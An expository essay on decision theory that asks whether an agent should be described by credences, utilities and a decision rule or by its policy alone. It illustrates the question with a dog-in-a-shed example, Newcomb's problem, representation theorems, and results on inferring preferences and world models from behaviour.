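# Whether to describe agents by credences, values and decision theories, or by their policies alone

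## The question and the parts of a decision

Philosophers and economists who study rational choice usually describe an agent, meaning anyone or anything that makes choices, by what it believes, what it cares about, and the rule it uses to choose an act based on those two. A shorter description gives only the agent's policy, which is what it would do in each situation it might face. Since beliefs, values and a rule together always yield a policy, the question is whether they are worth including in the description.

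The philosopher Joe Carlsmith encountered this question in a series of four essays on anthropic reasoning, which he finished on 1 October 2021 with *SIA > SSA, part 4*. Anthropic reasoning is reasoning from the fact that one exists, or about which of several observers or moments one is. The third essay includes an aside on betting. People often test a theory of what to believe by asking which bets it would lead someone to take. Carlsmith had mostly avoided that test because the right bet in anthropic cases also depends on how the bettor reasons from beliefs to acts, how much she cares about other people in her position (sometimes copies of herself), and whether she keeps to commitments she would have made before she learned what she now knows. With so many factors to consider, he admitted to some temptation to "moosh them together". One could then ask only which commitments would have been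 good to make, and act on those without talking about probabilities.

He thought this approach had merits, mainly that it focuses on action, but he preferred to keep credences, values and decision theories separate. He thought that someone who talks only of policies will miss implications and subtleties that they would have noticed by using the separate notions. The notions also seemed to him to be different things. For example, "do I believe this dog exists" is a different question from "do I love this dog".

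He offered both reasons modestly, as a current preference, in a passage he wanted to get through quickly. The dog remark appeals to how things seem, so it won't do much to persuade anyone who already thinks "belief" is just a way of talking about behaviour. The point about subtleties needs cases to support it. He already had one in Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about a person who wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss, where people with different beliefs can accept the same bets. A simpler case shows the parts of a decision more clearly.

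### A dog in a shed

A dog may be in the shed at the bottom of a garden. A woman in the house is fond of the dog and can walk down to see it or stay where she is.

Her credence that the dog is there is her degree of confidence that it is, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, in this case 0.9. Her utilities are numbers for how good she considers each outcome: +7 if she goes and finds the dog, −3 if she goes and finds an empty shed, and 0 if she stays. The utilities are meaningful only relative to one another. If we doubled them all, or added five to each, she would choose exactly as before.

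A decision theory, in the sense that matters here, is the rule that turns credences and utilities into a choice. The standard rule tells her to pick the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For going, that is

0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × (−3) = 6.3 − 0.3 = 6.0.

If *p* is her credence, going is worth 10*p* − 3 and staying is worth 0, so she should go whenever *p* is above 0.3. Her credence is 0.9, well above that threshold, so she goes.

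She could first listen at the back door. She has a 0.98 chance of hearing a bark if the dog is in the shed, and a 0.2 chance if the shed is empty, because the neighbours also have a dog. She then uses Bayes' rule to revise her prior, the 0.9 she held before listening. She adds up the probabilities of each way the observation could have come about, and her new probability is the share of that total from the cases where the dog is in the shed.

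The probability of a bark with the dog there is 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882, and the probability of a bark with the shed empty is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.020. These add up to 0.902, so after a bark the probability that the dog is there is 0.882/0.902, or about 0.978. The probability of silence is 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 with the dog there and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.080 with the shed empty. These add up to 0.098, so after silence the probability that the dog is there is 0.018/0.098, or about 0.184.

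| What she hears | Chance of hearing it | Credence in the dog afterwards | Expected utility of going | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bark | 0.902 | 0.978 | 6.78 | Go |
| Silence | 0.098 | 0.184 | −1.16 | Stay |

The first and last columns together give her policy. A policy is a function that gives what the agent does after each observation it might make. Her policy is to go if she hears a bark and stay if she hears silence. Two observations and two acts allow four possible policies. Her credences, her utilities and the rule pick out this one, but the policy itself contains no credences or utilities.

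Confidence and affection enter the calculation at different places. Her confidence is in the 0.9 and in her estimates of how a dog in a shed is likely to behave. Her affection is part of the 7, which is what the visit is worth to her after subtracting the burden of the walk. Affection therefore helps to set the threshold her probability has to exceed (0.3 with these numbers), and confidence determines whether it does.

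Suppose she loved the dog far more, so that finding it was worth 20. After silence her credence would still be 0.184, but the credence she needs to make going worthwhile would drop to 3/23, about 0.13. Going would be worth about 1.2, so she would walk down to the shed. Suppose instead that finding the dog was still worth 7 but her prior rose to 0.99. Silence would lower her credence only to about 0.71, and going would be worth about 4.1. She would walk down in both cases, though in the first she would think the shed was probably empty and in the second she would expect to find the dog.

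### The rule is a part of its own

Every serious candidate for the decision theory gives the same answer about the shed, which is why the theory has looked like mere arithmetic so far. Her walking down the garden doesn't put the dog there, and once she has taken account of what she heard, it isn't a sign that the dog is there either. To see the choice of theory make a difference, we need a case in which an act is a sign of something it doesn't cause.

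William Newcomb, a physicist, thought of such a case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A person faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque, and she may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. Earlier, a reliable predictor forecast her choice. If the forecast was that she would take only the opaque box, it now holds $1,000,000. If the forecast was that she would take both, it is empty. She knows all of this. The payoffs, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, are:

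| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *Causal vs. evidential decision theory*, Donovan sets the predictor's accuracy at 99%, which makes the arithmetic easy. We assume that each extra dollar is worth the same to her, however many she already has.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected utility conditional on your performing it. A person who follows it asks what she should expect to find, given that she is someone who takes one box, and then asks the same about taking both:

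- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

She takes one box, and it isn't close.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. A person who follows it reasons that the million is either already in the box or not, and that nothing she does now will change that. If *q* is her credence that it is there, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × *q* and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is, so she takes both.

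These two people can disagree about what to do even though both think the predictor is right 99 times in 100, both want more money rather than less, and neither has made an arithmetic mistake. They may even have the same credence that the money is in the box. They differ in the rule they use to choose, which is why decision theory is counted as a third part alongside credence and utility.

Philosophers have long disagreed about who is right. Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers end up richer. Causal decision theorists, with whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry openly sides, reply that the set-up rewards irrationality and that the one-boxer passed up $1,000. A compromise view judges the policy and the act separately. It holds that it is rational, before any prediction is made, to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though doing so is irrational when the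 time comes.

Philosophers disagree about whether EDT must favour one box. Ellery Eells argued that the choice and the prediction have a common cause in the chooser's beliefs and desires. If she knows what those are, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction, the 99% no longer affects the conditional sums, and EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. David Lewis and others answered that some choosers don't know their own minds that well. So which act EDT recommends depends on what the chooser believes, including what she believes about herself.

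Carlsmith used a variant of the problem to show how to keep the parts separate. In this variant both boxes are transparent, and someone who can see the million still wants to take only that box. He thought she should believe what she sees and take one box, rather than look for principles of belief that would persuade her that the box is opaque. Her beliefs then follow the evidence, and her decision theory alone explains the odd-looking act.

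A policy for the transparent case specifies an action for each thing she might see. *Coherent Care*, a post about updateless choice (doing what the best policy, judged from the prior, prescribes for one's situation), gives one such policy, which is to take one box if both are full and to take both if only the small one is full. Someone could follow this same policy because of her decision theory, because she has a strange belief about what makes money appear in boxes, or because she dislikes being rich.

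### What "merge them" can mean

People who prefer to describe agents by their policies alone may be making quite different claims, and evidence for one claim may not support another.

Some mean that the parts are not real. Elliott (2026), in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, calls this view constructivism. It holds that preferences are fundamental and that probabilities are constructed to represent the pattern in them. Realists hold that credence is a real psychological quantity that helps to cause the preferences. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, similarly distinguishes "mentalistic" from "behaviouristic" interpretations, and observes that philosophers typically hold the first and economists the second. A constructivist would say that the woman in the house prefers going after a bark and staying after silence, and that the 0.9 and the 7 only represent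 those preferences. Realists think that something the 0.9 stands for is one of the reasons she gets up.

Nobody finds a decimal when they examine their own mind, and a realist needn't expect one. Suppose her credences are put on a scale from 0 to 10, so that the dog gets 9 and the empty shed gets 1. Going then scores 60 and staying scores 0, so she still goes. In *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Elliott treats this kind of change as no more significant than a change from metres to inches. His kind of realist does claim that credence and utility are independent factors, so that any credence the theory allows could occur with any utility it allows.

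If the woman is told that the dog is at the vet, her credence should drop sharply while her affection stays the same. If the dog bites her, the reverse should happen. Realism gains some support if people's confidence and affection regularly change separately in this way, and if tracking them separately predicts what people do next. If the two only ever changed together, the constructivist would have a good case. Carlsmith's remark about the dog is relevant here as testimony that the two seem distinct from the inside.

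The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example meant to support the realist. A person who is confused about bets may have preferences that suggest he gives heads a probability of 60%, when the record of past tosses has actually led him to a credence of 40%. If credences only summarized preferences, he could not have a credence of 40% while his preferences fit 60%. The constructivist can deny that he has this credence, so the example supports the realist only if there is evidence of the 40% apart from his bets, such as what he expects to see when the coin lands.

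A different claim, incompatible with the claim that the parts are unreal, is that they are real but cannot be known from behaviour. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, defends a strong version of it, taken from David Lewis. Suppose that an ordinary man, Karl, really does maximise expected utility and update on his evidence by Bayes' rule, and that an interpreter knows everything his senses ever took in and every choice he ever made. Lewis argued that a great many systems of belief and desire would still fit this history, some of them wildly unlike the sensible one, and that something other than fit would be needed to rule them out.

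Elliott accepts the representation theorems that Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage each proved, but denies that they conflict with Lewis. Many people read these theorems as showing that if someone's choices satisfy certain conditions, then exactly one system of graded beliefs and desires makes sense of them, apart from rescaling the numbers for the desires. This reading suggests an obvious objection to Lewis, but Elliott replies that what the theorems count as "choices" is not what Lewis's interpreter has to work with.

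The evidence on this claim is mostly mathematical. A single pair of agents who have different beliefs but make the same choices in every situation is enough to show that choices of that kind don't determine beliefs. Rebutting the claim in general would require a uniqueness theorem that starts from choices a person could actually face. More laboratory data on how people bet won't rebut it if every rival interpretation fits the new bets as well as the old ones.

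Even if the claim is true, it is only about behaviour, and there are other ways to find out what somebody believes. Carlsmith's doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority?* (2022), gives an example in which he knows that a coin toss decided whether the sandwich he is about to eat is poisoned. Someone offers him a bet that pays $100 if it is poisoned and costs him $100 if it isn't. He turns it down because $100 would be worth little to him if he were about to die. Anyone who inferred his credence from this refusal would put it below 50%, but we know it is exactly 50% because it comes from his knowledge of the coin toss.

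The mildest claim is that an agent doesn't need the parts to decide. This could be true even if credences are real and easy to discover. If the woman had a card that said "bark, go; silence, stay", she would do exactly as well as if she had worked through the table, and she wouldn't need the 0.9 or the 7. Carlsmith's worry about lost subtleties is an objection to this claim. To support it, we would need a case in which someone who has only the card does worse than someone who kept the calculation.

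Someone also had to write the card, and in the shed example that took a prior, two likelihoods for each observation and three utilities. To show that deciding can do without these parts, one would have to produce a good policy without using any of them at any earlier stage. Carlsmith doubted that this was possible. If you plan to act on the commitments you would have made from some earlier standpoint, he asked, how do you know which commitments to make without credences? And if you do have credences, which ones should you use?

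The answer may depend on the purpose of a theory of choice. Okasha argues that the mentalistic interpretation is better for describing how people choose, but that the behaviouristic one is indispensable for saying how they ought to choose. If he is right, a psychologist has good reason to describe the woman's confidence and her affection separately, while someone who only wants to tell her whether she is choosing rationally may have to start from her preferences.

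## Why behaviour alone does not separate credences from values

Two people can have very different credences and still make the same choice as each other after any observation. The expected utility formula shows how to construct such a counterpart for the woman in the house.

Write *w* for a possible world (the dog is in the shed, or the shed is empty) and *P*(*w*) for the agent's prior credence in it. *L*(*o*|*w*) is the chance of making observation *o* in that world, and *U*(*w*,*a*) is the utility of act *a* there. By Bayes' rule, her credence in *w* after observing *o* is *P*(*w*)*L*(*o*|*w*) divided by the total probability of *o*. That total is the same whichever act she is considering, so it has no effect on how she ranks them. She therefore picks the act with the highest value of

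Σ *P*(*w*) × *L*(*o*|*w*) × *U*(*w*,*a*), summed over the worlds.

Credence and utility enter this sum only as a product. If we multiply the prior credence in each world *w* by any positive weight *k*(*w*), rescale the credences to add up to 1, and divide the utility of every act in that world by *k*(*w*), the weights cancel. The rescaling multiplies every sum by the same factor, so the acts keep their order after every observation and the whole policy is unchanged.

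In the shed example, suppose the weight is 1/9 for the world with the dog and 9 for the world without it. The prior for the dog being there changes from 0.9 to 0.1, the value of finding the dog from +7 to +63, and the value of finding an empty shed from −3 to −1/3. Suppose these new numbers describe the woman's sister, who agrees with her about how likely a bark is in each world.

| | The woman | Her sister |
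|---|---|---|
| Prior credence in the dog | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Utility of finding the dog | 7 | 63 |
| Utility of finding an empty shed | −3 | −1/3 |
| Credence above which she goes | 0.3 | 0.005 |
| After a bark: credence, and expected utility of going | 0.978, 6.78 | 0.353, 21.99 |
| After silence: credence, and expected utility of going | 0.184, −1.16 | 0.003, −0.16 |

Both walk down to the shed if they hear a bark and stay where they are if they don't. After silence, though, the woman thinks the chance that the dog is there is almost one in five, while her sister puts it at about one in 360. After a bark, the sister thinks the shed is probably empty, but she walks down anyway because she would be so delighted to find the dog and hardly minds a wasted trip.

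A bet would not expose the difference. Suppose a ticket pays $10 if the dog is in the shed, and the woman values an extra dollar equally in both worlds. She would pay up to $9 for it. The sister's utility for money has to be divided in the same way as her other utilities, so an extra dollar is worth nine times as much to her as to the woman if the dog is there, and a ninth as much if it isn't. At a price of *x* dollars, her possible gain is worth 0.1 × 9 × (10 − *x*) and her possible loss 0.9 × (1/9) × *x*. These are equal when *x* is 9, so she would also pay up to $9. Anyone who inferred the sister's credence from the bet would get 0.9, when it is 0.1.

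People often value things differently in different circumstances, though nobody values money that differently depending on where a dog is. Carlsmith's poisoned sandwich was an extreme case. A reader's comment on Demski's *Probability is real and value is complex* (2018) gives a milder example from finance, where people price derivatives using "risk-neutral" probabilities. Suppose an investor's credence in a recession is 0.2 and a dollar is worth twice as much to her in a recession as in good times. She would pay up to 33 cents for a ticket that pays $1 in a recession. Someone with a credence of 1/3 who valued dollars equally in both cases would pay the same. The second description is the risk-neutral one, and it is useful for setting prices even if the investor doesn't think a recession is that likely.

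### How Savage gets a single probability

Leonard Savage's theorem, from *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), seems to show that behaviour can separate credences from values, because it derives a unique probability from preferences. Easwaran notes in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (2014) that such theorems take preferences as given and derive both probabilities and utilities from them. So it matters what Savage assumed about the utilities.

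In his theory an act assigns a consequence to each state of the world. Probabilities belong to states and utilities to consequences, and *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics* points out that he took states and consequences to be different kinds of things. If $10 is a consequence, it has the same utility in every state. This rules out the trick with the weights, because dividing utilities by *k*(*w*) would make the same $10 worth different amounts in different states unless *k* was the same everywhere, in which case the credences wouldn't change either.

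Some of Savage's axioms test whether a person's values depend on the state. One requires that if she prefers one consequence to another, she prefers it in every state she considers possible. A person who would rather have an umbrella than a sun hat when it rains, and the reverse when it's dry, fails this test if we count umbrellas and sun hats as consequences. Another requires that the prize not affect which of two events she would rather bet on. But the sister passes these tests on money bets whenever the woman does, because they make the same choices. Savage's method then gives both a credence of 0.9.

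The theorem is still correct that only one probability fits the preferences *if* the utilities don't vary with the state. But it can't establish that condition, and the sister's utilities do vary with the state.

Utility is state-dependent when the value of an outcome depends on which state of the world is actual. In "State-Dependent Utilities" (1990), Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane argued that Savage's probability is unique only relative to a decision about which prizes have the same value in every state. They illustrated this with two currencies whose exchange rate is uncertain.

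In a simple version, a dollar will be worth either 100 yen or 150 yen. Someone is indifferent between a ticket that pays $1 if the rate is 100 and one that pays $1 if it is 150. If dollars have constant value for her, her credence in each rate must be 1/2. But we could also describe the tickets as paying 100 yen and 150 yen. If yen have constant value for her, her credences must be 0.6 and 0.4, because 0.6 × 100 = 0.4 × 150. Each description uses a utility that doesn't vary with the state, and each gives a "unique" probability. Both also fit the same choices among all other tickets, because any payment in dollars is also a payment in yen. Her choices therefore can't justify assuming that dollars, rather than yen, have constant value.

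### Asking about more than acts

One response is to ask the agent about more than her own acts. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory does this by giving both a probability and a desirability to every proposition, including "the dog is in the shed" and "I walk down the garden". A proposition's desirability is how good it would be to learn that it was true. Schwarz gives Jeffrey's rule for combining desirabilities in *A note on the scaling of desirability*. If two propositions can't both be true, the desirability of "one or the other" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities.

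The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a theorem about when a ranking of propositions has this form. A central condition is that if you prefer A to B and they are incompatible, "A or B" must rank between them. Bolker (1998) calls this averaging in *The Logic of Decision*, a talk honouring Jeffrey. Samet and Schmeidler (2019) describe the theorem as representing the ranking by a ratio of two measures, which are quantities that add up over incompatible propositions, as probability does. Desirability doesn't add up this way, but probability multiplied by desirability does, and dividing that product by the probability gives the desirability.

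More than one pair of measures can give the same ranking. If *P* is probability and *V* is desirability, we can replace them with

*P*′ = *P*(*cV* + *d*) and *V*′ = (*aV* + *b*)/(*cV* + *d*).

This is the Jeffrey-Bolker transformation, in which *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are fixed numbers that must satisfy three conditions. To preserve the ranking, *ad* − *bc* must be positive. The quantity *cV* + *d* must be positive for every proposition with a positive probability, because otherwise some new probabilities would be zero or negative. This quantity must also equal 1 for a proposition that is certain to be true, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

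The transformation works because *P*′ and *P*′*V*′ are both weighted sums of the old measures, *P* and *PV*. Both are therefore still additive over incompatible propositions, as Jeffrey's averaging rule requires. The first condition makes *V*′ rise whenever *V* rises, so the ranking stays the same.

Suppose a student is waiting for a letter that she thinks is equally likely to be an acceptance, worth 1, or a rejection, worth −1. With *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 1/2 and *d* = 1, her credence in acceptance becomes 1/2 × 3/2 = 3/4, and its value becomes 1/(3/2) = 2/3. Her credence in rejection becomes 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and its value becomes −1/(1/2) = −2. On the first description she is unsure and has as much to gain as to lose, while on the second she expects to get in and would take a rejection very badly. On both, the average value is 0, and she ranks acceptance above no news and no news above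 rejection. Varying *c* between −1 and 1 can make her credence in acceptance anything between 0 and 1.

Jeffrey's agent reveals more than one who only chooses acts. The weights in the shed example could be any positive numbers, but here they must have the form *cV* + *d*. Suppose that the woman and her sister each think they have a 50% chance of going, whether or not the dog is there. For the woman, the news "I go" is worth 6.0 and the news "the dog is there" is worth only 3.5, because half the time she wouldn't go and find it. For her sister, "I go" is also worth 6.0, but "the dog is there" is worth 31.5. They therefore rank the two propositions in opposite orders. Their choices of acts wouldn't show this, because neither of them can choose whether the dog is there.

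*Bayesian utility* (2009), a post by Vladimir Nesov, describes a way of mixing probability and utility like this. In a reply under the post, Nesov noted that you can't pick any prior you like and then find a utility function to make it fit a given preference. That is true of rankings of all propositions, but not of policies in examples like the shed, where any prior that gives both worlds some chance can be made to fit. Demski admits that it "might be a little absurd" to require an agent to have preferences between any two events, and he would prefer a theory that only required preferences about things the agent can control. Such a theory would bring back much of the freedom that Jeffrey's extra questions removed.

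Even with the extra questions, the probability is unique only if some propositions are arbitrarily good and others arbitrarily bad. In that case *c* has to be 0 and the credences stay the same, because any other *c* would make *cV* + *d* negative somewhere. If there is a limit to how good or how bad things can get, other values of *c* are available. So whether we can use Jeffrey's theory to work out what someone believes depends on whether her utilities have a limit in either direction, which has no obvious connection to her beliefs about dogs or letters.

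### What Demski and Nesov conclude

Demski, who credits Scott Garrabrant with the geometry, draws each event as an arrow. The arrow's horizontal length is the event's probability, and its vertical length is that probability times the event's value. Combining two incompatible events means adding their arrows, and the value of an event is the slope of its arrow. Rotating all the arrows together changes the probabilities and values but leaves the arrows in the same order, as long as they all stay on one side of some line through the origin.

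Demski's example is a traveller who can take a left or a right path and thinks that two worlds are equally likely. In Left World, the left path is worth +1 and the right path −1. In Right World, the right path is worth +0.5 and the left path −0.5. The traveller gives each path an even chance of being taken, values going left at 0.25 and going right at −0.25, and so goes left. Demski then rotates the picture by 30 degrees. The difference between the paths in Left World doubles to about 4, but the traveller now thinks that taking the left path makes it about 75% likely that this is Right World. Going left is still better, because the bigger stakes make up for the unfavourable evidence.

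It is strange for a traveller to treat their choice of path as evidence about which world this is when nothing in the story connects the two. When a commenter asked how there could be any such correlation, Demski agreed that it was weird, but said that it follows from the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms and that axioms like Savage's are "cheating" when they exclude it. We could exclude it here by assuming that the traveller's choice is no evidence about the world, and in this example only the original credences would then remain. That may well be the sensible description, but we would have chosen it by assuming something about the traveller's beliefs that their preferences don't establish.

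Demski concludes that probabilities and utilities are "inextricably intertwined, and meaningless in isolation". He adds that this makes it more natural to regard probabilities as measuring how much an agent cares about what happens in each world. Nesov summed up his own version as "No simple morality, no simple probability". A commenter replied that the transformation was interesting but this conclusion didn't follow from it.

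The commenter seems to be right, and the same goes for "meaningless in isolation". The mathematics shows that a ranking of propositions usually fits several pairs of credences and values. We can conclude that a credence means nothing without a value only if we also assume that a credence is nothing more than its part in the ranking. Someone who thinks credences are real mental states will reject that assumption. Another commenter on Demski's post preferred to follow the physicist E. T. Jaynes and derive the laws of probability from conditions on coherent belief before bringing in utility.

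If behaviour doesn't settle how to separate credences from values, it is puzzling that people find the separation so natural. Dai (2009), in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, suggested that it is partly a matter of convenience. Nesov had pointed out that two probability functions can represent the same preferences as a probability function and a utility function, but then both would need updating on new evidence. Evolution may also have favoured putting as much as possible of people's disagreement into their values. If two people start from the same prior and trust each other, one can tell the other what she now believes without going through all her evidence.

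Nesov answered that the choice of representation isn't very interesting because it doesn't affect behaviour. Dai disagreed, and gave the example of Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that would work out what people would want if their mistaken beliefs were corrected. Such an AI would have to tell beliefs and values apart, because it would replace some of the beliefs but respect the values. Nesov's answer is reasonable if we only want to predict what an agent with a fixed policy will do, but it doesn't help if we want to change the agent's beliefs without changing its values.

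### When the decision rule is unknown too

So far we have assumed that the agent maximises expected utility. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function, which says how good each act is in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of her rationality and biases. They also imagine an observer who already knows her full policy and how her environment works.

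Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy, because for every reward function there is a planner that ignores it and outputs the observed policy.

The observer could therefore describe the woman in the house in any of these ways:

- She likes finding the dog and does what best achieves that.
- She dislikes finding the dog and reliably does what is worst by her own lights.
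- She cares about nothing, and just goes after a bark and stays after silence.
- All she wants is to go after barks and stay after silences, and she always does what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the observer can't rule out the last three descriptions by choosing the simplest one, even though they are contrived and most people would dismiss them at once. They measure a description's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward function that fit a policy can be used to compute that policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. But someone who has the policy can build the "cares about nothing" description from it by adding a few lines of code, and the same is true of the "all she wants" description. These two descriptions are therefore about as simple as any that fit the policy can be. The description on which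 she does what is worst by her own values is about as simple as the ordinary one, because it only adds a minus sign in front of the planner and another in front of the reward.

The first theorem is certain but unsurprising, because it places no restrictions on what a planner can be like. The point about minus signs assumes only that the programming language wasn't designed to favour the sensible description. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could invent a language in which that description was the shortest, and that nobody has a settled definition of a "reasonable" language. They also conjecture that the sensible description of a real person is much more complex than the silly ones, because it would have to include exact details of her biases, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate and why it has less effect on what she will pay for wine.

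Mistakes of this kind could harm the person being described. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about unreliable reward signals to someone who knows nothing about which reward function is right. Whatever policy he follows, his loss compared with the best policy is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function.

The problem is less serious when a person is known to be rational. Her choices in a single environment may fit many reward functions, but an observer who sees her optimal policies in enough environments can recover her rewards, apart from the choice of scale. If her rationality is in doubt, watching her in more environments may not help. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and that these judgements often agree. They infer that people share "normative assumptions", not learned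 from observation alone, about what someone is likely to want and what counts as approximately rational.

### When a policy does reveal a model of the world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, an observer can work out from its policy how its environment behaves. This seems to suggest that behaviour alone can separate credences from values.

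The environment must have finitely many states, with every state reachable from every other, and at least two actions. The chance that an action leads from one state to another must not change over time. In the original theorem, the agent can see the full state and never randomises. The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between sequences, and its policy determines what it does for each goal and each history of events. For every goal with up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have, where δ is between 0 and 1.

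The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose the latch on a shed door opens on 70% of tries, and we want to learn this number by watching someone who knows how the latch behaves. We tell her to call "low" or "high" and then try the latch ten times. If she calls "low", she succeeds if it opens at most *k* times, and if she calls "high", she succeeds if it opens more than *k* times. The chance of more than six openings is about 0.65, and of more than seven about 0.38. If she is trying to succeed, she will call "high" when *k* is 6 and "low" when *k* is 7. We can infer from where she switches that the latch opens roughly 70% of the time.

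With longer sequences the estimate improves. If *p* is the true probability of a transition, the error is at most

√[2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

When *p* is 1/2 and the agent is perfect, this comes to 0.1 for goals with 51 steps and 0.01 for goals with 5,001. If δ is less than 1, we can make the error as small as we like by using long enough goals.

This works only if the goals involve several steps. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is perfect at goals it must achieve immediately after its first action, and show that its policy puts no useful limits on any of the transition probabilities.

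In experiments, the same team trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The average error in the recovered model was still low, and it shrank at about the rate in the formula as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that randomise, although the estimate is less accurate for agents that randomise and δ must be below 1/2. He also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav reach a similar result for partly hidden environments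 that an observer can restart.

None of this contradicts the argument about products, because the observer in these theorems already knows the goal. Success counts as 1 and failure as 0 however the latch behaves, so we can't divide the utilities by a weight that varies from world to world. The theorems also assume the agent is good at reaching its goals, so the observer can rule out that it is trying to fail.

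The theorem also recovers a fact about the latch rather than a belief about it. Richens and colleagues contrast this with Savage's approach, which might assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts purely at random and has learned nothing. To recover the agent's own model, they assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible by the standards of that model, instead of assuming that it does well in the real world. The same procedure then gives that model, with the same limit on the error. But this version assumes that the agent has a model and mostly acts on it. They also say that even the original theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan, or settle what it "knows" in any deeper sense.

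### What would settle the split

Richens and colleagues point out that their method complements planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the world, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a model, and their method derives the model from a policy and a goal. Since each method needs two of the three to find the third, an observer who has only the policy needs separate information about either the agent's values or its credences. The observer also needs to assume that the agent is reasonably good at getting what it wants.

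Experimenters often supply the values by paying people in money and assuming that a dollar is worth the same to them however the bet turns out. This assumption is hard to doubt for a $10 bet on a coin toss in a laboratory, but much less plausible for a bet on whether you have just been poisoned, or for a large bet on a recession. More choices of the same kind won't show whether the assumption holds, so we have to rely on what else we know about the person and the bet.

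We could also start with the credences. Joyce (1999) proves a theorem in the style of Bolker's that takes both probability and preference as basic. We might get the credences from the person's evidence, or we might ask her. The woman thinks there is a 90% chance of hearing a bark and her sister thinks there is a 28% chance, so honest answers would tell them apart. But we would have to trust the sister to say what she thinks, because paying them for accuracy wouldn't help. The payments would be worth different amounts to her depending on whether the dog was there, and by her own lights she would gain most by giving the same answers as the woman.

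Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proposed another method, which uses imaginary acts where a separate chance experiment determines both the prize and the state of the world. For the shed, we could ask each sister to imagine that someone draws a ball from an urn with one red ball and nine white ones, and puts the dog in the shed only if the ball is red. With a 10% chance of finding the dog, going is worth −2 to the woman and +6 to her sister. The woman would stay and her sister would go, so we could tell from their answers that they value the visit differently. But we would have to assume that both of them believe what we told them about the urn and set their credence at 10%. If the woman thought the draw was rigged, we would mistake her suspicion for indifference to the dog.

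## Whether believing a dog exists and loving it are different kinds of state

All the methods for telling the woman apart from her sister assume that each of them has a credence and a value. As Carlsmith remarks, believing that a dog exists and loving it seem to be different things, which gives us a reason to accept this assumption without appealing to anyone's choices. We can test whether they differ by looking at what each attitude responds to.

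### What the dog remark supports

Barks, paw prints and vet's bills are evidence that the dog exists, and a visitor who has seen the paw prints and the bills and still thinks there is no dog has probably made an error. The woman may also have reasons for loving the dog, such as its good nature and their ten years together, but a visitor who knows about these and still feels nothing for it has made no error.

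If a woman believes a dog exists and there is no dog, her belief is false. Her love for the dog can't be false, though it might be unwise if the dog bites. If she is devoted to a dog that a relative made up in his letters, her mistake is believing the letters, not loving the dog.

If she learns the dog has died, she stops believing it is alive, but she still loves it, and she grieves. She also stops walking to the shed. A neighbour who never liked the dog doesn't go there either, so you can't tell the two of them apart by that choice.

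If her husband thinks the shed is empty, the two of them disagree about a fact, and they can open the door to check. If he agrees that the dog is there but doesn't love it, they can't settle the difference by looking, and they may both know the same things about the dog.

These differences make a good case that belief and love are separate notions in ordinary thought. The remark is weaker as a defence of credence and utility, partly because it compares a belief *that* something is so with an attitude to a particular animal, whereas credence and utility both concern ways things might turn out. A fairer comparison is between believing that the dog is in the shed and wanting it to be there. Most of the contrast remains, since a bark from the shed is evidence for the belief but not for the wish, and if the shed is empty, the belief is false while the wish is only unsatisfied.

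Love also depends on belief in a way that utility doesn't. The woman could hardly love this dog if she had never thought it existed, but someone who is certain that the shed is empty can still rank finding a dog there above not finding one. Love is only one of the things that can affect a utility. The 7 in the shed example already excluded the burden of the walk, and somebody else might arrive at 7 because a neighbour pays her to check on the dog.

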